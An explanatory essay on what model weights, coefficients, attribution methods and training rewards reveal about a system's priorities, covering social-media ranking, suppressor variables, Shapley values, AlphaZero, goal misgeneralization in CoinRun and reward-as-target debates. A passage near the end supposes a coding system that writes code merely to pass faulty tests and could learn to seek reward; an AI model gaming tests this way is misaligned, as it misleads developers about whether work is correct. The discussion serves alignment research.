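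His point was about the multiplier, but it applies to the weights too. A viewer sees only the top of a ranking. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts and shows 35. If a post needs a score of 0.10 to be shown, one whose score quadruples from 0.02 to 0.08 still doesn't appear, while one that rises from 0.09 to 0.10 does. Viewers' responses to that post then become part of the history the model uses for its next predictions, so an early difference may grow or disappear.

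This is also why the published code can't settle what the platform prioritises. In 2023 Twitter withheld the trained models and user data for privacy reasons, so outsiders couldn't work out how changing a weight would affect real feeds. X has since released a small trained model that people can run, but it doesn't reproduce the behaviour of X's users. More accurate predictions would also rearrange feeds even if every weight stayed the same. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that in October 2026 Musk announced a new model that better predicts how long someone will look at a post.

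To learn about outcomes, researchers have to look at what users receive. One study covered in 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* found that replies made up only 6.8% of participants' interactions but had an outsized influence on what X showed them next. Participants often replied to posts that conflicted with their own values, and then got more of them. Someone who knew only that the published weights favor replies over likes might have predicted more friendly conversation. The study doesn't show that the reply weight caused this result, since replies also influence the feed through the history that the model uses.

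### Facebook's five points for "angry"

Facebook's weights for emoji reactions are a useful comparison because people outside the company eventually saw some of the reasoning behind them. From 2017, Facebook's ranking counted each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus used internal documents to describe the reasoning in "Five points for anger, one for a 'like'", published in *The Washington Post* in October 2021.

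The documents support the claim that Facebook gave the "angry" reaction a weight of five to increase engagement. "Love" and "sad" had the same weight, and the stated theory was that posts which attract many reactions keep people engaged. Staff warned early on that the change could favour controversial posts and let in more spam and abuse, so the company had some notice of the risk. By 2019 its data scientists had confirmed that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material. Facebook can be seriously criticised for accepting a risk of promoting anger in order to increase engagement, but the weight alone doesn't show that it set out to reward anger.

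The documents also contain evidence about outcomes, which comparing the weights of five and one could not have provided. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight on "angry" to zero. According to the *Post*, the company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their activity on the site did not fall.

X occasionally explains its reasons for a change. In July 2026 its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced a change to make people's posts more visible to accounts that they follow and that follow them back. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) reports him saying that the lack of this information had made replies feel like a battleground full of strangers. The August code includes a bonus that seems to be part of the same effort. It raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts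 between such accounts. A design claim has good support here because the higher weight is consistent with the stated purpose.

For most of the other weights, only the number is available. If the published values are the ones X uses, they show which predictions raise or lower a post's score for a given viewer, and how much of one offsets another. The signs are fair evidence of intention, since it is hard to see why anyone would put −234 on reports except to keep posts away from people likely to report them. The sizes are much weaker evidence, at least until X publishes how common each action is. To find out how a weight affects what people see, someone has to change it and compare the feeds.

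## What does a learned coefficient say about importance?

The credit manager's −6 was a guess about who would default, and the lender can replace it with a number fitted to its repayment records. If the fitting program produces the same formula, adding one late payment to any application, with everything else unchanged, still lowers the score by six points. A linear coefficient guarantees only this effect on the score, whether a person or a program set it.

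The guarantee is enough to explain a single decision. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give a formula for how much each input of a linear model contributed to one person's score:

contribution = coefficient × (this person's value − average value)

When a lender refuses credit, the CFPB's commentary lets it cite a shortfall from the average, which is the same thing as a negative contribution. The lender can therefore give its reasons without knowing why the program produced −6.

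We can't conclude from a fitted coefficient that late payments are a warning sign, or that a borrower who started paying on time would become a better risk. This is true even after we allow for units and ranges, which affect learned coefficients as much as hand-set weights. People tend to expect such findings about borrowers because the coefficient comes from data.

### A large coefficient on an uninformative input

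Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe a model that needs an input which, by itself, carries no information about the target. One sensor on the scalp picks up a brain signal s mixed with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. Another sensor picks up only the disturbance:

x1 = s + d
x2 = d

A program that learns to recover s from the two readings will learn x1 − x2, which equals s exactly. If d is 3, the sensors read 4 and 3 when s is 1, and 2 and 3 when s is −1, so the differences are 1 and −1. The coefficients of x1 and x2 are 1 and −1, which makes the two sensors look equally important, even though x2 was 3 both times and anyone who saw only x2 would learn nothing about s. Statisticians call x2 a *suppressor variable* because it gets its coefficient by cancelling noise in another input.

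The program's result is correct. Suppose s and d are independent, with variances of 1 and 4. The best linear model using x1 alone accounts for a fifth of the variance in s, while the model with both inputs accounts for all of it.

A suppressor can even have the largest coefficient in the model. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, a classifier uses two channels to distinguish two mental states, and the second channel's average reading is the same in both states. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. This raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the true state to 0.92, from 0.83 with the first channel alone. Both weights are positive because the noise in one channel tends to be high when the noise in the other is low. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues,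 2023) derives the general rule that, for two inputs of this kind, the suppressor's weight relative to the informative input's weight is proportional to the correlation between their noise, with the opposite sign. The sign and size of the suppressor's weight therefore depend on the noise. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses such weights to decide where to cut and might remove the wrong tissue.

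Their remedy is to multiply the covariance matrix of the inputs by the coefficients. (A covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance.) In the first example, x1 has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, x2 has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4, because d is all they share. The calculation is:

- x1: 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1
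- x2: 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0

Each result is the covariance between an input and the model's output. The second is zero because the output is s, and x2 is unrelated to s. Haufe and colleagues call the transformed numbers a *pattern* and the original coefficients a *filter*. The filter extracts the signal from the readings, and the pattern shows which readings contain it. The two agree only if the inputs are uncorrelated, which the researchers say rarely happens in brain recordings.

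### Which explanation methods credit the suppressor?

Researchers have developed many ways to measure how important each input is to a model, partly because most modern models have no simple coefficients to read. Wilming and his co-authors derived the results the popular methods would give for a two-input problem with a suppressor. The table shows the results of some of these methods for the two sensors, assuming that s and d are normally distributed with variances of 1 and 4.

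| Method | Calculation | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | Read it from the model | 1 | −1 |
| Deletion | Set the coefficient to zero and find the rise in mean squared error | 5 | 4 |
| Permutation importance | Shuffle the input's values between cases and find the rise in mean squared error | 10 | 8 |
| Pattern | Multiply the covariance matrix by the coefficients | 1 | 0 |
| Main effect | Find the share of the output's variance that goes with the input | 0.2 | 0 |

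Deletion and permutation importance both score the suppressor four-fifths as high as the sensor that picks up the signal. Wilming and colleagues prove that several other methods also assign it importance, including LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a complicated model's behaviour around a single case. Counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change in the inputs that would reverse a decision, also involve changing the suppressor.

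The methods that assign the suppressor zero importance all use the correlations in the data as well as the model. One of them, FIRM, computes the square root of the numerator in the main-effect formula that Paruolo and his colleagues applied to university rankings. The main effect of x2 is zero because the model's average output is the same at every level of the disturbance.

### Correlated inputs

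Few real inputs are completely unrelated to the target. But an input that does carry information can still get a coefficient with a surprising sign. Suppose the lender wants to predict how much money it will lose on each loan. It uses the borrower's late payments and the number of times the borrower phoned to ask for more time. Late payments have a correlation of 0.6 with losses, calls have a correlation of 0.4 with losses, and the two inputs have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. With every variable measured in standard deviations, ordinary regression gives:

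- late payments: (0.6 − 0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.8²) = 0.78
- calls: (0.4 − 0.8 × 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.8²) = −0.22

Borrowers who call more tend to cost the lender more, because they have usually also paid late more often. But among borrowers with the same number of late payments, those who call more cost the lender less, so the coefficient on calls is negative and each call lowers the predicted loss. The coefficient supports "calling is a good sign" only when comparing borrowers with equally many late payments.

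The sign is also sensitive to small changes in the correlations. If the correlation between calls and losses were 0.5 instead of 0.4, the coefficient on calls would be +0.06 and the one on late payments would fall to 0.56. The predictions would change much less. A borrower whose late payments are one standard deviation above average will typically have made calls 0.8 standard deviations above average, and both versions of the model predict a loss 0.6 standard deviations above average for such a borrower. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a guide for medical researchers, makes the same general point that strongly correlated inputs can make the coefficients hard to interpret but don't threaten the model's predictive performance. This depends on new cases having roughly the same correlations as the old ones.

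In the extreme case, two inputs are identical, such as a lender's own count of late payments and a credit bureau's count that always matches it. Coefficients of −6 and 0 then give exactly the same scores as 0 and −6, −3 and −3, or even 4 and −10, so the choice among them depends on the fitting method, not the data. Chen and colleagues describe how the Lasso, which penalises the total size of the coefficients, tends to keep a few inputs from a correlated group and set the rest to zero, while the Elastic Net spreads the weight among them. A zero on the bureau's count may therefore result only from the lender's use of the Lasso.

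### Equally accurate models

The problem goes beyond pairs of similar inputs. Breiman (2001) considered a regression that may use any five of 30 variables. He argued that many of the roughly 140,000 possible sets generally predict almost equally well, and illustrated this with three equations whose errors are within 1% of each other. Only one variable appears in more than one equation, and its coefficient is −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same incident.

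He had also seen it in neural networks. He trained a small network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 different solutions with about the same error. Each gave a different picture of the data. If the lender had published one such solution as its finding about what matters in a borrower, the finding would have depended on the random starting weights.

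Some people respond by looking for the single best model, but a 1% advantage in error is poor evidence that a model has identified the right variables. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose studying all the good models together. They first define how much one model relies on an input:

model reliance = error with the input scrambled ÷ normal error

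A reliance of 1 means that scrambling the input makes no difference to the model's error, and a reliance of 2 means that scrambling doubles it. The range of reliance runs from the lowest to the highest value among all models of a chosen type whose error is within a chosen tolerance. If even the lowest value is well above 1, no model of that type can predict well without the input. If the range starts at 1, some model of that type predicts well without relying on it.

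For the lender's duplicate counts, the range for either count starts at 1, because a formula can ignore that count and use the other. The range has no upper limit unless the analyst restricts the size of the coefficients. Coefficients of 94 and −100, for example, also give the same scores, but scrambling either count would then ruin the predictions. So we can say that the records of late payments matter for predicting default, but we can't tell from the data which record matters.

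Fisher and colleagues applied this method to COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. The developer keeps its formula secret, so the researchers studied models that reproduce its scores fairly accurately. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them are probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion rests on their assumption that at least one of these models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. It also doesn't settle whether the scores are fair, because it is only about how much they depend on these inputs.

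Two models of one dataset can also give the same input different importance because they can represent different relationships. *Contraceptive ever-use among women of reproductive age in Northern Ghana* reports that knowledge about contraception was not statistically significant in a logistic regression (p = 0.642) but ranked second in importance in a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The random forest was more accurate, so this isn't a case of the Rashomon effect. The study suggests, but did not test, that the effect of knowledge may be curved or depend on other inputs, which a sum of weighted inputs can't capture.

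### Reading coefficients as causes

Even when every accurate model agrees about an input, and the input really is associated with the target, changing the input may not change the outcome. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known example, a 1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One of the models learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

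This was a true pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care was so effective that they died less often than other patients. If hospitals had used the model to decide whom to admit, they might have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that was keeping them alive. The model's predictions were accurate for patients who received the usual care, but the hospitals needed to know what would happen to patients without it.

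The case also shows that a readable model is useful when its reader knows the causes behind the data. Doctors could see that the rule about asthma was wrong as medical advice because they knew how hospitals treated asthmatics. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the team decided against using them on patients, partly because a network might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

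A related mistake in epidemiology is to read every coefficient in a regression as the same kind of causal effect. Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland criticised this habit in *The Table 2 Fallacy* (2013), named for the table where medical papers often print these coefficients. Researchers usually choose the inputs to isolate the effect of one factor, so the coefficients on the other inputs mean something different.

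Suppose researchers want to know how blood pressure affects the risk of a stroke, and they include age in their regression because older people have both higher blood pressure and more strokes. Say that ten more years of age raise blood pressure by 5 points, that each point adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk, and that ageing adds another 1 percentage point in other ways. The full effect of ten more years is 5 × 0.2 + 1 = 2 percentage points. But the regression holds blood pressure fixed, so its coefficient for ten years of age is only 1, half the full effect. The coefficient for a point of blood pressure is 0.2, which is its full effect if nothing else interferes. A reader who takes both coefficients as full effects will therefore underestimate the effect of age, even though the regression is correct.

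Suppressors can also lead readers to draw the wrong causal conclusions. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In their model, 15% of patients have diabetes, which raises the reading by 40, and each gram of carbohydrate at breakfast raises it by 0.4. Breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes. A logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. We can calculate from their figures that one trained on a large amount of such data would learn a coefficient of 0.4 on the glucose reading and −0.16 on each gram of carbohydrate.

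The negative coefficient is right for diagnosis. Suppose a patient's reading is 130. After a breakfast with 20 grams of carbohydrate, the probability of diabetes is over 99%, because so little food can't explain such a high reading. After 60 grams it is about 21%, and after 100 grams it is below 0.1%. The coefficient doesn't measure an effect of breakfast on diabetes, so it doesn't show that a large breakfast protects people against the disease.

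We can't detect this mistake from the coefficient alone, because an input that really protected people could also have a coefficient of −0.16. Martin and Haufe therefore argue that people need causal knowledge to interpret measures of importance, and that no amount of observational data can generally replace it. They propose a measure of how informative breakfast would be about diabetes if someone had set the glucose reading to a given value instead of observing it. Breakfast doesn't affect a reading set this way, so the measure assigns it no importance. To compute the measure, however, a researcher must already know which variables affect which, so it is better suited to checking an interpretation against known causes than to discovering causes.

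### Important to the model, or informative about the world?

An engineer might object that this understates the importance of suppressors. Unplugging the sensor that picks up only the heartbeat raises the model's error from zero to an unacceptable level. Similarly, a doctor interpreting a glucose reading should ask about breakfast. On this view, methods that assign importance to the suppressor are right, and a method that gives it zero leaves out something the model depends on.

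The engineer is right about the model. Calling x2 "important" could mean that the model relies on it or that it carries information about s, and only the first is true in this example. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes inputs that influence a model's decisions from inputs that are statistically related to the target. In its example, a disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of a blood marker differs between the sexes. A model diagnoses the disease better if it knows the patient's sex, but a clinician who sees that sex is "important" may wrongly conclude that one sex is more at risk.

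To prevent this, Wilming and colleagues suggest that an input should count as important only if it is statistically related to the target. That seems too strict as a general definition. Suppose the target is whether two coins land on the same side. Neither coin alone gives any information about the target, so the definition makes both unimportant, even though together they determine the answer. Martin and Haufe agree that looking at inputs one at a time isn't enough. It would be better to keep both meanings and require people to say which one they intend.

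Chen and his co-authors reach a similar conclusion about *Shapley values*, one of the most widely used measures of importance. To calculate them, we reveal a case's inputs to the model one by one, record how much each input changes the expected output, and average these changes over every possible order. The difficulty is what to assume about the inputs that are still hidden. An *interventional* Shapley value ignores their correlations with the revealed inputs, whereas an *observational* one uses those correlations to predict them.

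For the two sensors reading 4 and 3, with the same normal distributions as before, the results are very different:

- interventional: 4 for x1 and −3 for x2
- observational: 0.9 for x1 and 0.1 for x2

Both pairs add up to the model's output of 1. The interventional values show x2 as a major influence, which it is when one reading changes and the other stays fixed. The observational values assign most of the output to x1, because only x1 carries information about s by itself. They still assign a little to x2, since knowing the disturbance helps us interpret x1. So a measure that accounts for the correlations in the data can still give a suppressor a nonzero value.

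Chen and colleagues describe interventional values as true to the model and observational values as true to the data, and argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict default on a large set of loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by one kind of Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The predicted risk fell much further when they used the interventional ranking. For a linear model this is almost bound to happen, because the interventional value is exactly how much the output changes when an input is set to its average. The result shows how an applicant can get a better score, but not whether the applicant would become more likely to repay.

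In their other experiment, they wanted to learn about the world. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso model and ranked the genes by each kind of value. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes, because the Lasso had often selected only one gene from a correlated group, while observational values divide the credit among the whole group. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would rather have the whole group than one gene selected arbitrarily.

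Observational values can even credit an input that the model doesn't use. When Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a model that predicts mortality, it still received credit because it is correlated with inputs the model did use, such as waist circumference. This is wrong as a claim about what the formula contains, but it might be useful to a regulator who wants to know whether a lender's formula depends indirectly on a characteristic it officially leaves out. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still uses the distinction, comparing both kinds of Shapley value in an audit of predictions from US census data.

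### Networks without readable coefficients

A neural network has many weights, but usually none of them is the coefficient on an input. The nearest equivalent is the slope of the output, or how much the output changes when one input rises slightly. In a linear model this slope is the coefficient and is the same for every case, while in a network it can vary from case to case.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example with two signals, s1 and s2, and a disturbance d. The inputs are s1 + d, s2 − d and d alone, and the target is whether s1 and s2 have the same sign. The best model cancels the disturbance and multiplies the two signals. The slope of that product with respect to the third input is s1 − s2, which is positive in some cases and negative in others. The third input carries no information about the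 target by itself, yet methods that rely on local slopes assign it importance almost everywhere.

Gjølbye and colleagues extended Haufe's transformation to such models. They approximate the network with a linear model around one case, then apply the transformation using the training data near that case. In tests on images where they knew which pixels mattered, their method usually identified those pixels more accurately than established explanation methods. But in one of the harder tests, with moving shapes and correlated noise, two simple edge-detection filters did as well or better. The filters don't use the network and succeed because the shapes have sharp edges, so a method can do well in such a test without providing any information about the model. The filters lost their advantage on brain scans with more complicated backgrounds.

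*Feature salience* (2026) argues that suppressors are only part of the problem. According to its full title, a feature's salience, rather than its relevance to the task, "drives machine learning model explanations". If this holds widely, an explanation might highlight a watermark because the watermark is conspicuous, whether or not the network uses it to classify the image.

Language researchers once hoped that *attention weights* would be easier to interpret. In a network with attention, each word of a sentence gets a positive number, the numbers add up to 1, and the network uses them to take a weighted average of its information about the words. Despite their name, they are activations, because the network computes new ones for every sentence. A weight of 0.6 on "terrible" does not necessarily mean that the word accounts for most of a film review's negative rating.

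Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged this reading in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word, and found that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of importance, such as the change in the output after removing a word. They could also often find very different attention weights that gave nearly the same prediction for a sentence. In such a network, the information stored for each word includes information about its neighbours, so attention can move from one word to another without losing much.

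Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for one sentence at a time, separately from the rest of the network, and so had not shown that any trained network would produce those weights. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to match the original predictions with different attention, this was harder, and the resulting weights were less useful to a simpler model than the originals. They also pointed out that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. On some tasks, however, a network with equal attention on every word did just as well, so attention weights can explain little on those tasks.

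The dispute is partly about what an explanation has to do. Jain and Wallace's results count heavily against attention if an explanation must identify the only words that could have produced the prediction, but much less if it only has to describe one way the network could have reached it. Neither paper gives a reason to read a single attention weight as a measure of how much a word matters, at least without checking what happens when the word changes. The experiments date from 2019, and today's language models use many layers of attention, so the numbers don't transfer to them directly.

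Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). They studied methods that are *complete*, meaning the inputs' credits add up to the difference between the model's output and some baseline, and *linear*, meaning the credit in a sum of two models is the sum of the credits. Shapley values and integrated gradients, another popular method, have both properties. They showed that for sufficiently flexible types of model, including neural networks, such a method may do no better than random guessing at questions like whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output.

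For example, suppose a network scores applicants by income alone, the average score is 50, and one applicant scores 60. A complete method that uses the average as its baseline must give her income a credit of +10, because income is the only input. The score might keep rising with income, or it might peak just below her income and then fall. The credit is +10 in both cases, so she can't tell from it whether earning more would raise her score.

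Despite the theorem, these methods can work for some models. In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, and interventional Shapley values together with the applicant's data are enough to recover it. The theorem also doesn't rule out answering the applicant's question by other means. Bilodeau and his co-authors recommend first deciding what one wants to know about the model, then testing that directly. To find out whether a higher income would raise her score, the lender can enter a slightly higher income and run the network again.

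## Does the rule a system was trained on show what the system values?

A trained network's weights may be unreadable, but the loss or reward used to train it is usually a short formula that a person wrote. Whether it is reasonable to infer the network's values from that formula depends partly on when the system uses the formula.

The lender's program calculates S for every applicant, so changing the −6 changes the next decision. The reward for keeping the simulated tractor on its path helped set the network's weights during training. If the engineer deleted the reward code afterwards, the network would steer exactly as before.

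### Piece values in chess

Chess programs of both kinds exist. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon proposed a scoring rule built around the traditional values of the pieces:

score = 9 × (queens) + 5 × (rooks) + 3 × (bishops and knights) + (pawns)

Each bracket is the number of those pieces the program has, minus the opponent's number. Shannon also gave the king a value of 200 and included small terms for weak pawns and freedom of movement. The program looks a few moves ahead, scores the positions it could reach, and picks the move that leads to the best score the opponent can't prevent. If a programmer changes the queen's value from 9 to 4, the program will start trading its queen for a rook.

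For decades the strongest chess programs worked like this, with much longer hand-written rules. Stockfish, one of the best known, added a neural network in 2020 and dropped its hand-written evaluation entirely in version 16.1, released in February 2024.

DeepMind's AlphaZero program was never given piece values. It started with random weights and learned by playing against itself. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues explain in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) that its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a number v between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game. Training penalises the squared difference between v and the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss). It also adjusts the move probabilities to match the choices of a search through possible continuations. This training rule includes no term for the value of a piece.

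Tomašev and his co-authors nevertheless worked out piece values from AlphaZero's play. They fitted a much simpler model to 10,000 games that AlphaZero had played against itself at one second per move. This model predicts the result of a game only from the differences between the two sides' numbers of each piece. They then divided each piece's coefficient by the pawn's to get its value in pawns. They did the same for several variants of chess, including Torpedo, where pawns can advance two squares from anywhere on the board, and Pawn-sideways, where they can also move one square sideways.

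| | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon's rule | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| AlphaZero, ordinary chess | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| AlphaZero, Torpedo | 1 | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| AlphaZero, Pawn-sideways | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

By these figures, a rook is worth more than a knight and two pawns in ordinary chess (5.63 against 5.05) but less in Torpedo (3.58 against 4.25). The researchers trained a separate network for each variant using the same training rule, so nobody could have read either trade-off from that rule. A program using Shannon's numbers would treat the two sides as equal in every variant until someone changed the numbers.

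The values in the table come from game results, so they describe the network only indirectly. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) fitted piece values to v itself, using 100,000 positions and repeating the fit at different stages of training. The values settled close to the conventional ones after about 128,000 of the million training steps. They depended somewhat on the fitting method, because minimising squared errors gave the pieces systematically lower weights than minimising absolute errors.

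Even this doesn't show that AlphaZero stores a value for a queen. Suppose two positions have the same pieces, but in one of them White is about to lose its queen. A model that only counts pieces must give both positions the same score, while the network can give one 0.6 and the other −0.3. The figure of 9.5 is an average over many such positions, and no one can edit it to change how AlphaZero plays. The network may well compute something related to piece counts, since McGrath and colleagues could predict the difference in material from its activations. They point out that such predictions show a correlation, and that the network might be using something else that correlates with material. It is therefore fair to summarize AlphaZero's games by saying that it treats a queen as worth about nine and a half pawns, but this is a poor description of its components.

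### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

If a training rule can produce trade-offs that it never mentions, it may also fail to produce the goal that it does mention. The AI researcher Alex Turner made a well-known argument of this kind in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. It concerns *policy-gradient* training, in which a program lets the system act and then adjusts its weights roughly as follows:

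change in weights = step size × reward × (direction that makes the action more likely)

Suppose an agent smells pizza, walks towards it, eats it and receives a reward of 1. Training then strengthens the computations in the network that led the agent to walk towards the pizza. Those computations may respond to the smell of pizza and have nothing to do with the reward, which may not even be among the network's inputs. On this view, reward is a cause of the agent's habits, but further evidence is needed to show that the agent also aims for reward.

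Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without pizza over pizza without reward. An agent could pass this behavioural test without any internal representation of reward. But the agent never faces this choice in ordinary training, so success in training doesn't show which it would make. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to "model-free" policy-gradient methods, which don't plan using learned predictions of the consequences of actions.

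### Agents that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent may not pursue the thing that earned it reward in training. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents still crossed the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end.

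The reward formula correctly rewarded only collecting the coin, and the agents learned to collect it reliably. But "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour on every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

A success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent values the goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels still got the coin in 59.13% of levels when the coin was placed randomly, but it often touched the coin because the coin was in its way. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of levels, and the paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava.

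The results also depended on the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of them, the agents went for the coin much more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent could learn to find coins anywhere if the coins were spread over the rightmost fifth of each training level. The reward formula was the same for the agents that failed and those that succeeded, so no one could have told them apart by reading it.

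In another of Langosco's experiments, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Collecting keys had been useful in training only as a means of opening chests, but it continued to guide the agent's behaviour when extra keys no longer helped.

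The CoinRun system also shows why "the system's goal" may not refer to a single thing. Its training method used two learned parts, an *actor* that chooses moves and a *critic* that predicts future reward and helps to train the actor. The critic's predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and showing it a coin did not noticeably change them. It seemed to have learned to value the wall at the end. When the researchers made this wall permeable, the critic's prediction peaked just before it, but the actor went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. The same reward for collecting coins had therefore produced a critic that favoured walls and an actor that favoured moving right.

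### When a system might pursue reward after all

Turner's argument doesn't cover every kind of system. A forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, reports that the writer Gwern disagreed with him, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. The objection is strongest for systems that learn to predict reward and then choose the actions with the highest predicted reward, because they use a learned estimate of the reward at every decision, though not the training rule itself.

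AlphaZero is such a system. Its search favours moves that lead to positions with a high v, and v is a learned estimate of the game's result. The statement "AlphaZero plays to win" therefore has much better support than "the tractor network steers to earn reward". But a learned estimate can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. The CoinRun critic was also supposed to predict reward, and a system that planned with its predictions would have headed for the wall.

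A different argument applies to very capable systems, whatever algorithm trained them. Suppose a company rewards a coding system for passing ten automatic tests, one of which is faulty and fails correct programs. A system that tries to write correct programs will pass nine, while one that works out what the tests check and writes whatever passes will pass all ten. If the system writes programs just to pass the tests even occasionally, training will make it do so more often. A system that understood how its developers score it might find many such opportunities, and an aim like "get a high score" would work well in all of them.

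Turner has since replied that cheating on tests is mostly a matter of finding unintended solutions, which differs from seeking reward for its own sake. The distinction is real, but his original definition makes it harder to draw. A system that reliably prefers a cheat that passes the tests to a correct program that fails them is choosing reward over completing the task. Someone could test whether it is seeking reward or just trying to pass tests by separating the two, for example by telling it that today's tests don't affect its score. Moving the coin in CoinRun separated two possible goals in the same way. Until someone runs such a test, both descriptions fit the system's record equally well.

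### Why behaviour alone doesn't fix a reward

This difficulty is general. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), which asks what reward an observed agent is maximising. Suppose a robot stands on the middle of three squares and always steps right. Each row of this list gives possible rewards for the left, middle and right squares:

- 0, 0, 1
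- 0, 0, 10
- 0, 0.5, 1
- 0, 0, 0

Stepping right is a best choice in every row, including the last, where no action is better than any other because nothing earns a reward.

More observations can rule out some rows. If we block the right square and the robot reliably stays in the middle, we have some reason to think it ranks the middle above the left, as in the third row. But the first two rows differ only in scale, so a robot that maximises either will always act the same way. Langosco and colleagues, following earlier work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, distinguish this ambiguity from the kind that a new situation could resolve. The ambiguity between "get the coin" and "go right" is of the second kind, because moving the coin can resolve it.

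All this assumes that the robot is good at getting what it wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). The robot could have rewards of 0, 0 and 1 and always pick the best square, or rewards of 0, 0 and −1 and always pick the worst. It could also have no preferences, only a habit of stepping right. We can construct a version of each explanation that matches whatever the robot does in any situation, so we cannot tell them apart by experimenting on its behaviour.

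Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't find the right explanation by choosing the simplest, because the absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. Reversing both the rewards and the robot's way of choosing adds almost nothing to the description. With people, choosing the simplest explanation may even favour the wrong one, since an accurate account of someone's wishes and all their typical mistakes is likely to be longer than "they do what they do and want nothing". They conclude that we need assumptions about how an agent's choices relate to its preferences, and that these assumptions can't come from watching the choices.

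Such assumptions are often reasonable. For example, we can reasonably assume that the CoinRun agent wasn't trying to go left and failing. We don't need to assume anything about Shannon's program, because we can read in the code that it picks the move with the highest score. The problem is more serious when behaviour is nearly all the evidence we have and the system is neither simple nor reliably competent.

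Langosco and colleagues tried to make one such assumption explicit by comparing how probable a series of moves would be if the system were pursuing a goal with how probable it would be if the system were just following fixed responses. In a small grid, where the possible goals were squares to reach, the method gave a 0.9999 probability of goal pursuit to a system that headed competently for the wrong square, and only 0.07 to one that got stuck. But these figures depend on which goals and responses the analyst considers possible, and the researchers say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

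### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

The problem is pressing for language models because their training rules specify so little about particular values. Developers typically train them to predict text and then to give answers that people approve of. Neither objective sets how much a kayak is worth compared with a horse, so Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between such options.

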